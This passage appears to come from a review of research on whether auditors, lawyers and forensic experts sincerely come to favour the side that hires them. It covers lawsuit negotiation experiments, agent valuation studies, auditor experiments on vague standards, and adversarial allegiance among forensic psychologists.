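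Part of the trouble may be unconscious, if the auditor half-accepts a vague explanation to avoid a confrontation. But much of it looks like a lack of confidence or of support from superiors. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* argues more generally that incentives and circumstances can stop auditors from acting on doubts they already have. A partner who will back a junior auditor against the client would probably help more than any exercise in correcting bias, and whether the partner does so depends partly on how much the firm would lose if the client left.

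## Do people believe the biased judgements they make for a client?

Whether a reminder, a reviewer or a fine can correct auditors depends partly on whether they believe their own biased judgements. An experimenter can test for this belief by asking people for a second judgement that nobody on their side will see, and paying them if it is accurate.

Suppose an agent tells a client that the client's company is worth $18 million, then gives a private estimate and is paid for accuracy. A private estimate of $14 million would mean the agent deliberately exaggerated to the client. An estimate of $18 million would mean the agent probably believes the figure, and $16 million would suggest a mix of exaggeration and belief. If bias is deliberate misreporting, private estimates should be near $14 million, while Bazerman and his colleagues would expect them to stay close to $18 million.

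### The motorcycle case

The lawsuit experiments that Bazerman and his colleagues relied on were based on a case about a road accident in Texas. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students 27 pages of papers from the case. Stark and Milyavsky, who later reused the file, describe it in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (2019). A car had hit a motorcyclist from behind at a dangerous intersection, and the motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000. The driver admitted drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether this had affected their driving. No witness saw the collision, and the motorcyclist may have been partly at fault.

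The experimenters assigned each participant at random to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and told both sides they had the same papers. Each pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement. The defendant started with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 the plaintiff received. If they failed to agree, they had to accept a judge's award and pay legal costs. Before negotiating, each participant wrote down what they thought the judge would award and what they considered fair, knowing that the other side would not see either figure.

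Plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher, on average, than defendants did, according to a review of the experiments by McAdams (1998). Their ideas of a fair settlement differed by $17,709. The actual award was $30,560, so the predictions of people who had read the same papers differed by almost half the award. The further apart a pair's predictions were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

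Comparing the two groups can reveal bias without a correct answer to measure them against. The "judge" was an expert in civil litigation who had put a value on the file, and another expert might have chosen a different figure. But chance alone decided who became a plaintiff, so the two groups should have made the same predictions on average. They did not, so at least one group's predictions were biased. We cannot tell from the gap which group was biased, or whether any particular participant was.

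The predictions also seem sincere. The other side would not see them, and the judge had already set the award, so a plaintiff gained nothing by writing down an inflated figure.

### Learning one's side after reading the file

If people slant the evidence as they read it, they should be less biased when they read it before knowing which side they are on. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same four researchers, tested this with graduate students in business, law and public policy. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 72 per cent settled, compared with 94 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. McAdams notes that the two sides' predictions differed only in the first group.

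That last result is less informative than it sounds. According to Autor's (2006) lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, participants in the second group learned their roles only after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair. They could not favour their own side before they knew which it was, so their predictions were bound to agree on average.

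The settlement rates are better evidence. Everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated and had the same reason to bargain hard, yet those who had read the file before learning their role settled more often. They may have read the evidence more fairly, or they may have stuck to the estimate they had just written down, in which case the benefit came from committing to an estimate early.

Participants also rated 16 arguments, eight for each side, by how important they thought a judge would find them. They tended to give more weight to the arguments for their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude from this series of experiments, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. However, participants rated the arguments after spending up to half an hour pressing some of them and resisting others in the negotiation, so the ratings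 may partly reflect the bargaining rather than their initial reading.

The effect of learning one's role early also looks smaller than it did in 1995. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Early knowledge of one's role again made settlement less frequent, but by substantially less. A Bayesian analysis, which measures how far new data should change one's confidence in competing explanations, shifted much of the credibility towards there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nonetheless call the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted statistically for the whole difference in settlements. That seems generous. The effect was in the same direction, but the 22-point difference found in 1995 is probably an overestimate.

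In these lawsuits people learned their side and their financial interest at the same moment, so the experiments cannot show whether learning about a payment earlier matters by itself. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues studied advisers who recommended one of two investments and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned which investment carried the commission before they compared the two, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned early recommended that investment more often. Both groups could earn the same money for the same bad advice, so greed alone cannot explain the difference. Advisers who had already formed an honest opinion apparently found it harder to talk themselves out of it.

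In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia, who had worked on that study, let people choose whether to learn about the incentive before or after they judged. Some preferred to judge first, as if to protect themselves from the incentive. A larger group preferred to learn about the incentive first, which left them room to distort their beliefs. Many people therefore seem to have some sense of how self-deception works, even if they do not notice it when they do it.

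An auditor knows who the client is, and who pays, before opening the first file. Audit firms could still delay some information about the client's interests. For example, a second partner could judge the warehouse refit from the engineer's letter and the maintenance records before learning which treatment the client wanted or how much the client was worth to the firm.

### Advocates with nothing to win

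Participants in the motorcycle case played the parties to a dispute and could win or lose a few dollars. An auditor works for someone else and is not a party. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied people whose position was more like an auditor's. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student speaking for the government, one speaking for the defendant, and one playing a Supreme Court justice. The argument usually lasted ten minutes. The students then predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

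Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had represented the defendant. The justices fell in between, at 40 per cent. Nobody earned anything for defending a side in the survey, and most students had known their role for less than an hour. In one semester, students had known their role for five days, and the gap was about the same, although Spamann did not assign the semesters at random.

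Following work by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" or "motivated reasoning". The bias remains after people have given up the role and no longer have any reason to want their old side to win. This fits a different explanation, in which people who work on one side of a case gradually arrange the evidence into a coherent story and then find that story convincing, perhaps without needing to want its conclusion.

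Spamann thinks the mechanism matters little in practice, since a lawyer's advice is wrong either way. It matters more for auditing. A partner who spends weeks working through the client's reasons for spreading the cost of the refit might come to find them persuasive even if the fee were guaranteed. Removing the financial motive would do little to reduce that bias, but a colleague who had not heard the client's case could help a good deal.

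Spamann also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70 per cent of participants being unbiased, so it does not support the claim that impartiality is impossible for everyone.

### Payments, warnings and lists of weaknesses

In a 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein relied heavily on failed attempts to remove the bias in the lawsuit experiments, concluding that these failures "demonstrate clearly that the self-serving bias is unconscious and not deliberate". The researchers paid participants for predicting the award accurately and had them write an essay arguing the other side's case, but neither made a measurable difference. Teaching participants about the bias made no measurable difference either, and they then expected to find it only in their opponents.

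Participants in the 1995 experiment earned an extra $1, which Stark and Milyavsky call largely symbolic, if their prediction came within $5,000 of the award. Since participants gained nothing by exaggerating in private, even $1 should have been enough to make a deliberate exaggerator write down their real opinion. But it gave participants little reason to reread 27 pages. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the predictions were sincere than that incentives cannot improve them.

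Larger rewards have not worked much better so far. Engel and Glöckner had students work for the prosecution or the defence in a simulated criminal case and offered them €100 for accurately predicting the ruling, but the offer did not reduce the bias. Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle file to students at 12 American law schools and promised gift cards of $50 or $100 to the ten whose predictions came closest. Because 492 students completed the study, the average student could expect to win only a dollar or two.

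None of these sums is close to what an auditor could lose in a lawsuit. The results count against the idea, found in economic models of motivated belief, that people deceive themselves less when they have more to gain from being accurate, but only for small stakes and for people limited to a fixed file. An auditor who fears a fine can gather more evidence, for example by asking for another document.

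Reminders also had no clear effect. Spamann told half of the students in two semesters to bear in mind that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points without it, but there were too few students to rule out a useful effect.

One exercise did work. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, whose negotiation results counted towards their course grade. After reading the file, each student in about half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

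| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This gives some support to the view that the original predictions were sincere. Participants who privately knew how strong their case was would have learned little by listing its weaknesses, so the large change suggests that many of them had not thought much about those weaknesses. The change is also evidence that some people can correct this bias in themselves.

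However, the instructions may explain part of the effect. They told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the opposite. A student who wanted to oblige could have shifted their prediction in the suggested direction without changing their view of the case. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that participants in any experiment may respond to such cues. When Stark and Milyavsky used a version without one especially suggestive sentence, listing weaknesses still reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but the bias in judgements of fairness persisted.

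It is also unclear why listing weaknesses worked when writing an essay for the other side had not. Perhaps people can argue an opponent's case without believing it and still expect the judge to reject it, but listing a weakness in their own case requires them to concede something.

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues studied practising lawyers working on their own cases and could not reproduce the benefit of listing weaknesses. They suggested that deeper investment in real cases makes people harder to correct. Auditors are probably more like those lawyers than like students with an unfamiliar file, because they know the client, have a stake in the result and often have earlier decisions to protect.

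### Agents who advised buyers and sellers

The lawsuit experiments did not vary how people were connected to the side they favoured, so they could not show whether money or personal contact made the bias worse. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a first experiment with professional auditors, followed by two designed to answer this question. Each of these two had 112 participants, recruited through local newspapers and on two university campuses.

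Participants worked in groups of four, as a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report about E-Settle, an internet company that helped people resolve disputes. The buyer and the seller then each valued the company. Each agent reviewed their client's figure and either endorsed it or suggested changes, much as an auditor responds to a client's draft accounts. The agents also recommended the highest price the buyer should consider and the lowest the seller should accept. Both clients saw the agents' reports and then negotiated a price.

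Each agent also wrote a private report that only the experimenter would see. The instructions were to give their true belief and be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of this earned an extra $3. A private report could not help the client or affect the negotiation, so an agent who had exaggerated in public had no reason to do so in private.

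The agents' private valuations still favoured their clients. In experiment 2, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In experiment 3, the figures were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The private valuations of the buyers and sellers themselves in experiment 3 also remained far apart when they were paid for accuracy.

Agents saw their client's figure before writing their private report, so anchoring may explain part of the gap. In experiment 2, the agents' private valuations had a correlation of 0.63 with their clients' public ones. But the difference between the two sides remained after Moore and colleagues controlled for the clients' valuations.

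A harder objection is that the agents may have wanted to look consistent. They had just given a public opinion, and the experimenter would see both reports. Someone might give up a possible $3 to avoid contradicting themselves within the hour. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure even more strongly. That is a fair point, but an auditor who repeats a figure to avoid embarrassment does not necessarily believe it. Spamann's survey is less open to this objection, because students predicted the winner anonymously and had not publicly committed to a prediction.

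### Neither pay nor closeness clearly mattered

The two experiments were also meant to show what makes the bias stronger, but the predictions about this failed. In experiment 2, Moore and colleagues paid the agents in three ways. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in the client's favour. The rest received $3 and could earn up to $10 more if the client chose to give them further business after the negotiation. This last arrangement was the most like an auditor's, because the extra pay depended on whether the client was pleased with the agent.

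The researchers expected agents with more to gain to be more biased in private, but found no significant difference. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if the client did well, also favoured the client.

Pay did seem to affect what agents said in public. About half of the agents on a flat fee or a share of the result fully endorsed the client's valuation, but only 17 per cent of those hoping for further business did so. Agents in this last group were not being strict, since two-thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the client towards a more extreme figure, higher for sellers or lower for buyers. The evidence that endorsement varied with pay is a little weaker than the paper implies. The difference was significant in a regression, but the paper also gives a chi-squared statistic of 4.89 with two degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, not one below 0.05.

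If the pattern is real, it fits the economists' view fairly well, because money changed what agents told their clients, which the agents could control, but had no visible effect on what the agents believed.

Experiment 3 tested whether the bias grew as agents became closer to their client, as the researchers expected. All the agents earned a flat $9. Some never met their client and communicated through the experimenter. Others sat beside the client but only exchanged papers. The third group first spent a few minutes talking to the client about topics like their home towns and hobbies. Again, the researchers found no significant difference between the three groups.

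The private valuations of agents who never met their clients leaned towards the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents. This only hints at an effect of meeting the client, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. In any case, a few minutes of conversation gives an agent much less familiarity with a client than an auditor has.

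The groups were too small for either result to be strong evidence. Each experiment had 56 agents split across six combinations of role and condition, or about nine in each. The spread of valuations in experiment 2 suggests that the estimated difference in bias between two forms of pay would have a margin of error of roughly $8 million either way, about as large as the whole gap between buyers' and sellers' agents ($7.8 million). If a share in the client's result had doubled the bias, an experiment of this size would have failed to detect the increase about half the time.

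The evidence for an effect of taking a side is stronger, because that comparison used all 56 agents and found a gap in the same direction both times. The size of the effect is still uncertain. A similar calculation puts the true gap between $4 million and $11 million in experiment 2, and between $2.5 million and $8 million in experiment 3. Both experiments also used a single company, and one with clearer finances might have produced much less disagreement.

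These experiments support the psychologists' claim that people sincerely come to favour the side they work for. They neither support nor refute the claim that being paid by that side causes this, because every agent had a side and received some money, so there was no neutral or unpaid group for comparison. In practice, the client's payment may matter mainly because auditors learn from it whose side they are on.

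That distinction affects which reforms are likely to work. If the size or form of the fee biases beliefs, a fixed fee that the client cannot withdraw should help. If working for someone is enough to bias beliefs, an auditor on a guaranteed fee who still thinks of the company as their client will remain biased. It might then be better to change who the client is, as in Joshua Ronen's proposal to have insurers hire the auditors.

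Moore and colleagues suggest why money might affect beliefs less than loyalty does. People who take a partisan position for money can tell themselves that the money was the reason, so they need not change their minds. People who do it to be helpful have no such excuse, and may find it easier to decide that the client was right. If so, an obvious bribe would corrupt an auditor's report but not their judgement, while a friendly, reasonable client could do the reverse. The experiments were not designed to test this, and had too few agents per group to do so convincingly.

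The experiments also don't test the economists' main argument, because no agent could be sued or lose a licence for a wrong valuation, and the most an agent could lose was a few dollars. Moore and colleagues call the absence of legal and licensing penalties perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to professionals.

### What the agents knew about their own bias

After giving a private valuation, agents could bet on it. The bet would earn them $6 instead of $3, but only if their valuation came within $1.5 million of the experts'. In experiment 3, 57 per cent took the bet, although only 25 per cent of the valuations were that close.

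Taking the bet could be sensible even for an agent who expected to lose it, so these choices do not necessarily show serious overconfidence. An agent who saw a 70 per cent chance of being within $3 million and a 40 per cent chance of being within $1.5 million would expect to earn $2.10 without the bet and $2.40 with it. More importantly, the agents could not tell their good valuations from their bad ones. Their choices had no detectable connection with their accuracy in either experiment, and in experiment 3 they chose correctly 57 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

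However, the agents acknowledged some bias. In experiment 2, Moore and colleagues asked them how much their role had biased their private appraisal, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 10 (powerful bias). The average answer was 4.6. The agents also estimated how much their role had raised or lowered their figure.

| | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: private valuation | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
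| Experiment 2: own estimate of bias | $0.13 million too low | $0.89 million too high |
| Experiment 3: private valuation | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |
| Experiment 3: own estimate of bias | $0.61 million too low | $1.14 million too high |

Moore and colleagues compared the agents' valuations with the experts' $14 million. In experiment 2, buyers' agents averaged $4.2 million below that figure. The paper reports that sellers' agents were $2.9 million above it, but their average of $17.6 million implies $3.6 million. Comparing the two groups with each other avoids this discrepancy and doesn't depend on whether the experts were right. The groups were $7.8 million apart, and their own estimates of their bias add up to about $1 million, an eighth of the gap. In experiment 3, agents acknowledged about a third of the gap there.

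The 1997 article therefore went too far in calling the bias unconscious. It treated "unconscious" and "not deliberate" as one finding, but they are separate claims. People can know that they lean towards a client, dislike it, and still fail to correct for it because they underestimate how far they lean. There is reasonably good evidence that the bias is not deliberate, since people stayed biased when they gained nothing by it, but much weaker evidence that they are unaware of it.

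The answers may have depended on how and when the researchers asked. Participants in the motorcycle case learned about the bias as a general fact and thought it applied to their opponents. The experimenter asked the agents directly whether their role had influenced them, but only after they had finished their valuations. The question may have made them suspect that it had, and they may have noticed nothing while they were working. Agents who had known their figure was $0.89 million too high, and who wanted the $3, could have lowered it.

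Sanctions can have some effect on auditors who are partly aware of their bias, just as they can on auditors who have a little doubt about the accounts. But an auditor who recognises only an eighth of the bias will usually think a small correction is enough. Suppose the evidence supports a provision of $8 million for bad debts, and the auditor has come to believe that $4 million is right. Correcting for an eighth of the error would raise the figure to $4.5 million, and the auditor would sign the accounts believing they had been careful.

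## How strong is the bias among professional auditors?

Auditors' training and professional duty to be impartial may protect them from bias. Most of the people in the lawsuit and valuation experiments had neither, since they were students or members of the public. Moore and colleagues tested whether auditors are protected in the first of three experiments they published in 2010, using 139 auditors who worked full-time for one of the Big Four, the accounting firms that dominate American auditing. On average, the auditors were 29 and had five years' experience.

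Each auditor read five hypothetical cases that the researchers had chosen because GAAP gave no clear answer. Half read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor, such as a mutual fund, considering buying into the company. For each case, they said whether they accepted the company's accounting as complying with GAAP and what they thought the right figure was.

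Among 130 auditors who each judged five cases, those working for the company approved its accounting in 29 per cent of cases, and those working for the investor in 21 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in 100 (p = 0.037). These figures exclude nine auditors who asked the researchers to leave out their answers.

Researchers often express such a gap as an effect size called d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The averages in this experiment give a d of about 0.37. The estimate is imprecise, since the results are compatible with a true gap from about 0.5 to 15 percentage points.

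### Working for the company or for the investor

Both groups had been hired, so the experiment tests the effect of whom an auditor works for, not whether payment causes bias. The imaginary clients paid no money. In this respect the experiment resembles the later ones with buyers' and sellers' agents.

The study also had no neutral group. If auditors with no client would have approved 21 per cent of the cases, the company's auditors were 8 points too lenient. But if they would have approved 29 per cent, the whole gap came from the investor's auditors being too strict. The second possibility is plausible because a fund that is about to buy shares has good reason to worry that the accounts make the company look better than it is. Moore and colleagues, however, assumed that an investor would probably want to know the truth.

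The experiment may understate the effect of working for the company, because four of the five investor versions of the case descriptions call the company a regular client of KPMG, one of the Big Four. Moore and colleagues do not name the participants' employer, but if it was KPMG, the investor's auditors also had a reason to favor the company.

The auditors rejected the company's accounting nearly three-quarters of the time, although almost all real audits end in a clean opinion. Moore and colleagues had written the proposals to push the limits of accepted practice. In one case, a sporting goods chain sold $1.28 million of memberships, two-thirds of it for lifetime memberships, and counted it all as that year's income. If lifetime members keep shopping for ten years and the chain spreads the fees evenly, less than $200,000 belongs in that year. Nobody knows how long a "lifetime" lasts, so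 the correct figure was uncertain, but the company's was hard to defend. Working for the company might have made more difference if the proposals had been closer calls.

Participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen. Several feared that the firm's fate would reflect badly on them. Moore and colleagues found it striking that the role still mattered. An auditor who guessed the purpose of the study would probably want to look independent, so the form's title more likely reduced the gap than created it. Even so, people whose previous employer had just collapsed in an audit scandal are an unusual group from which to estimate how auditors normally behave.

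The auditors' own figures also leaned towards the company when they worked for it, but this is weaker evidence. The paper reports an F of 4.07 for the difference (F is the statistic used to calculate the p-value) and a p-value of 0.081. These do not match. In a sample of this size, an F of 4.07 gives a p-value of about 0.046, which would usually count as statistically significant. The printed averages imply an F of roughly 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.07, so the F is probably the error, and Moore and colleagues were right to call the result not significant. The appendix prints only one wording of the valuation question, which addresses the reader as the external auditor. If the investor's auditors saw the same wording, it would have blurred the difference between the groups.

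Half of the auditors worked out their own figure before they saw the company's, and the rest saw the company's first. The order made no detectable difference to how often they approved the accounts. This result gives no support to the proposal that auditors should make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's, although an exercise with five short cases is not a strong test of it.

The 2002 Harvard Business Review article had already reported the same experiment in a way that made the effect sound larger. According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, the 2002 article described auditors working for the client as 30 per cent more likely to accept its accounts. The rates published in 2010 differ by 8 percentage points, or 38 per cent in relative terms. A reader could easily take "30 per cent more likely" to mean 30 extra approvals in every 100 cases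 instead of eight. The 2002 article also suggested that the distortion must be much worse in a long relationship worth millions. It could be, but a client of that size also exposes the auditor to larger penalties, and the experiment had no penalties.

### Vague standards and risky clients

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether they would let a client use an aggressive method, meaning one slanted towards the result managers want. The answer depended on a vague rule about whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated".

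A judgment that an amount can be reasonably estimated can help or hurt a client, depending on the accounting rule. If a company must deduct a probable loss from its profit as soon as it can reasonably estimate the amount, managers who want a higher profit hope to hear that the loss cannot be estimated. If a company may record income from returnable goods only when it can reasonably estimate the returns, the same managers hope to hear that the returns can be estimated. Hackenbrack and Nelson gave different auditors different standards, so that judging that an amount could be estimated supported the aggressive method for some and the conservative method for others.

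The researchers also varied the risk that the client would expose the auditor to lawsuits and reputational damage. When the risk was moderate, auditors allowed the aggressive method and interpreted the phrase to support it. When the risk was high, they insisted on the conservative method and interpreted the phrase to support that instead.

The experienced auditors therefore seem to have interpreted the rule to fit the conclusion, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts. But auditors who knowingly chose the convenient answer and justified it afterwards would produce the same pattern, and the experiment did not measure private judgements that could distinguish the two. The experiment also supports the economists' view, because a greater risk of being sued reversed the direction of the auditors' decisions.

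Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, reviewed other experiments in which auditors were more lenient when they had more room for interpretation. Trompeter found that audit partners were more likely to accept an accounting treatment that raised a client's income when the standard was less precise. In an experiment by Salterio and Koonce, audit managers and partners generally followed precedents that all supported the same treatment, but tended to accept the client's preferred treatment when precedents were mixed.

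A survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley suggests that the same happens in practice, with a complication. They asked 253 audit managers and partners about clients who had tried to steer reported profit towards a figure they wanted, which is called earnings management. The respondents described 515 attempts. The table gives the share that the auditor made the client correct. In a structured attempt, the client changed the terms or timing of a deal instead of just making a favourable estimate.

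| | Attempts not structured | Structured attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 39% of 292 | 33% of 21 |
| Precise standard | 62% of 156 | 15% of 46 |

A precise rule helps an auditor refuse a client who has broken it, but it also lets clients design transactions that fall just outside it. For example, one American rule required companies to treat a lease much like a purchase if it ran for at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life. A company could avoid this by signing a lease for 74 per cent, and the auditor would find it hard to object.

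Auditors recognised all 515 attempts but let 56 per cent of them through, so much of this leniency did not come from failing to see the problem. They often explained that they could not prove the client wrong, that the item was too small to matter, or that it reduced that year's profit. The percentages are rough, because respondents chose which attempts to describe and clients who structure deals probably differ from those who do not.

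Auditors do not always resolve ambiguity in the client's favour. In an experiment by Nelson and Kinney, auditors reported more conservatively when the probabilities behind a decision were ambiguous than when they were exact. Nelson argues that vague standards allow incentives to influence auditors' judgements, and that the balance of incentives determines whether those judgements are strict or lenient. An auditor who fears a lawsuit, for example, may interpret a vague standard strictly.

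Tighter rules can also shift the bias from how people interpret the rules to how they interpret the evidence. When Cuccia and colleagues gave professional tax preparers a more demanding standard for the positions they could take, the preparers interpreted the evidence more generously and made decisions just as aggressive as under the looser standard. This supports the claim in the 2002 article that stricter rules would help little, at least when the evidence is as open to interpretation as the rule was.

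Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, tested a different remedy on managers and partners at Big Four firms. Some had to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of alternative accounting methods, as an SEC advisory committee had recommended. This made them stricter under less precise standards, although Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher had feared that comparing alternatives could backfire with committed auditors. A second procedure added steps that led auditors to think about the issue in increasingly abstract terms. It drew their attention from the client's wishes to the economic substance of the transaction, and made them stricter whether the standards were more or less precise.

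With the 74 per cent lease, an auditor who only compares accounting methods may still conclude that the client has met the rule, while one who asks what the company has acquired is more likely to object. Professional auditors can evidently be made less compliant without changing who pays them, although these results concern strictness, and an auditor can also be too strict.

### Do auditors discount distant lawsuits?

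The psychologists' case against sanctions depends partly on people discounting delayed penalties, but none of these experiments tests that discounting directly on auditors. Nobody in the three experiments by Moore and colleagues faced a legal penalty. Hackenbrack and Nelson varied how risky the client was, but not how long a lawsuit would take to arrive. Nelson's review describes dozens of experiments and surveys on how auditors, tax preparers and others apply standards, but none that varied the delay before a penalty.

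Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors were stricter when the risk was greater, which counts against the extreme view that they give future lawsuits no weight. But the result is little evidence of how much weight auditors give to delay in practice, because in a hypothetical case the fee and the lawsuit are both imaginary, so no immediate reward tempts the auditor.

A direct test could give auditors the same case, the same chance of the same penalty, and a real and immediate reward for satisfying the client. Some would be told that any penalty would come within a year, and others that it would take ten years. The experimenter would also need to ask for the auditors' private judgements, because a distant penalty might affect what they report without changing what they believe.

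### Forensic experts who did not know they were in an experiment

American courts provide a stronger test of professionals. Lawyers hire forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and these experts are supposed to give the same assessment whichever side hires them. In real cases, prosecution experts tend to see more danger than defence experts, but this may be because lawyers hire experts whose views already favour their side.

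Some experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death penalty cases they would accept. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those who would work for anyone.

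Daniel Murrie and colleagues removed this problem by assigning experts to a side at random in a study published in 2013, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. They offered experts two days of free training on two standard rating scales in return for coming back a few weeks later to score sex offenders' files, for which they would be paid $400. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts signed up and 108 returned.

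A retired lawyer then met the experts for 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to some and a defence lawyer to others. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the lawyer's remarks as slightly biased but realistic. When playing the defence, for example, the lawyer might say that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. The lawyer also hinted at further paid work. The experts then scored the same files, and only four guessed that the case was not real.

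One scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires experts to judge aspects of an offender's personality, such as remorse. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes for each.

| Scale | Room for judgement | Gap between the sides (d) |
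|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | More | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Static-99R | Less | 0.14 to 0.42, not statistically significant |

A randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time with a d of 0.85, and about 54 per cent of the time with a d of 0.14, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did, a large gap given that researchers scoring the same person usually come within two points of each other. When Murrie's team compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. Courts often treat a score of 30 as a warning sign, so six points could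 easily matter to an offender.

These larger effects are not directly comparable with the auditors' 0.37, because Murrie's experts worked for opposing sides, while an investor may simply want the truth. If prosecution and defence experts each moved equally far from a neutral score, each side moved by 0.28 to 0.43 on the PCL-R. The company's auditors moved about as far if the investor's auditors were neutral.

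The forensic experiment is better evidence in one respect, because participants thought they were doing real work for a real legal case. They had a professional duty to be objective and reputations to protect, but 15 minutes with a lawyer still affected their scores. This counts against the hope that norms and reputation will usually be enough to prevent bias. But both sides paid the same, so the experiment again tests the effect of having a side, not the separate effect of payment. The experts also didn't give a second, private score, so some of them may have knowingly favored the lawyer's side in the hope of more work.

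The gap between opposing experts' scores may be wider in real trials. Short describes an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 Texas trials, in which the gap in PCL-R scores was d = 1.03. In real trials, lawyers choose their experts and spend more time with them, and opposing experts may see different information, so no one can say how much of the extra gap comes from bias that developed after the experts were hired.

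### How much ambiguity matters

The difference between the two scales is good evidence that bias needs room for judgement. The same experts read the same files for the same side, and their scores diverged much less on the scale with clearer rules. McAuliff and Arter found a similar pattern among 25 experts assessing a police interview with a child. They concluded that experts may favour their own side more when the evidence is not blatantly flawed, according to a Palo Alto University summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. Twenty-five experts split between four conditions are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the others.

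Even when experts use a structured scale, bias may affect how they interpret the score. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a Static-99R score that made the risk look as low as possible, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because experts with different views may have chosen different sides. But it resembles what Cuccia and colleagues found among tax preparers.

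Later experiments with forensic experts have been less consistent. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant imagined being hired by the defence, the accuser's lawyer or the court. The court group served as a neutral comparison, which the experiment with auditors lacked.

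Participants rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 20 among experts for the defence, 27 among those for the accuser's lawyer and 28 among those for the court, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.06). If the differences are real, only the defence's experts moved away from the neutral position. A gap between two sides therefore does not necessarily mean that both are equally biased.

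The choice of evidence gave a slightly clearer result. Participants working for the defence put more emphasis on information that undermined the allegation than those working for the accuser did (p = 0.047), though neither group differed significantly from those working for the court. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that the choice of evidence may reveal bias that people suppress when they give an explicit rating. Similarly, an auditor could reach a defensible conclusion but document mainly the evidence that suits the client.

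Otzipka and Volbert also had about half of the participants compare three explanations of the allegation in a table, marking which evidence fitted each. This did not reduce the bias. Backof and colleagues got better results from comparing alternatives, but they measured how strictly auditors treated aggressive accounting, and a procedure can make people stricter without making them less attached to a side. Otzipka and Volbert also mention two earlier attempts to induce bias with the same letters from lawyers. Sauerland and colleagues succeeded, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not.

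### Does experience protect professionals?

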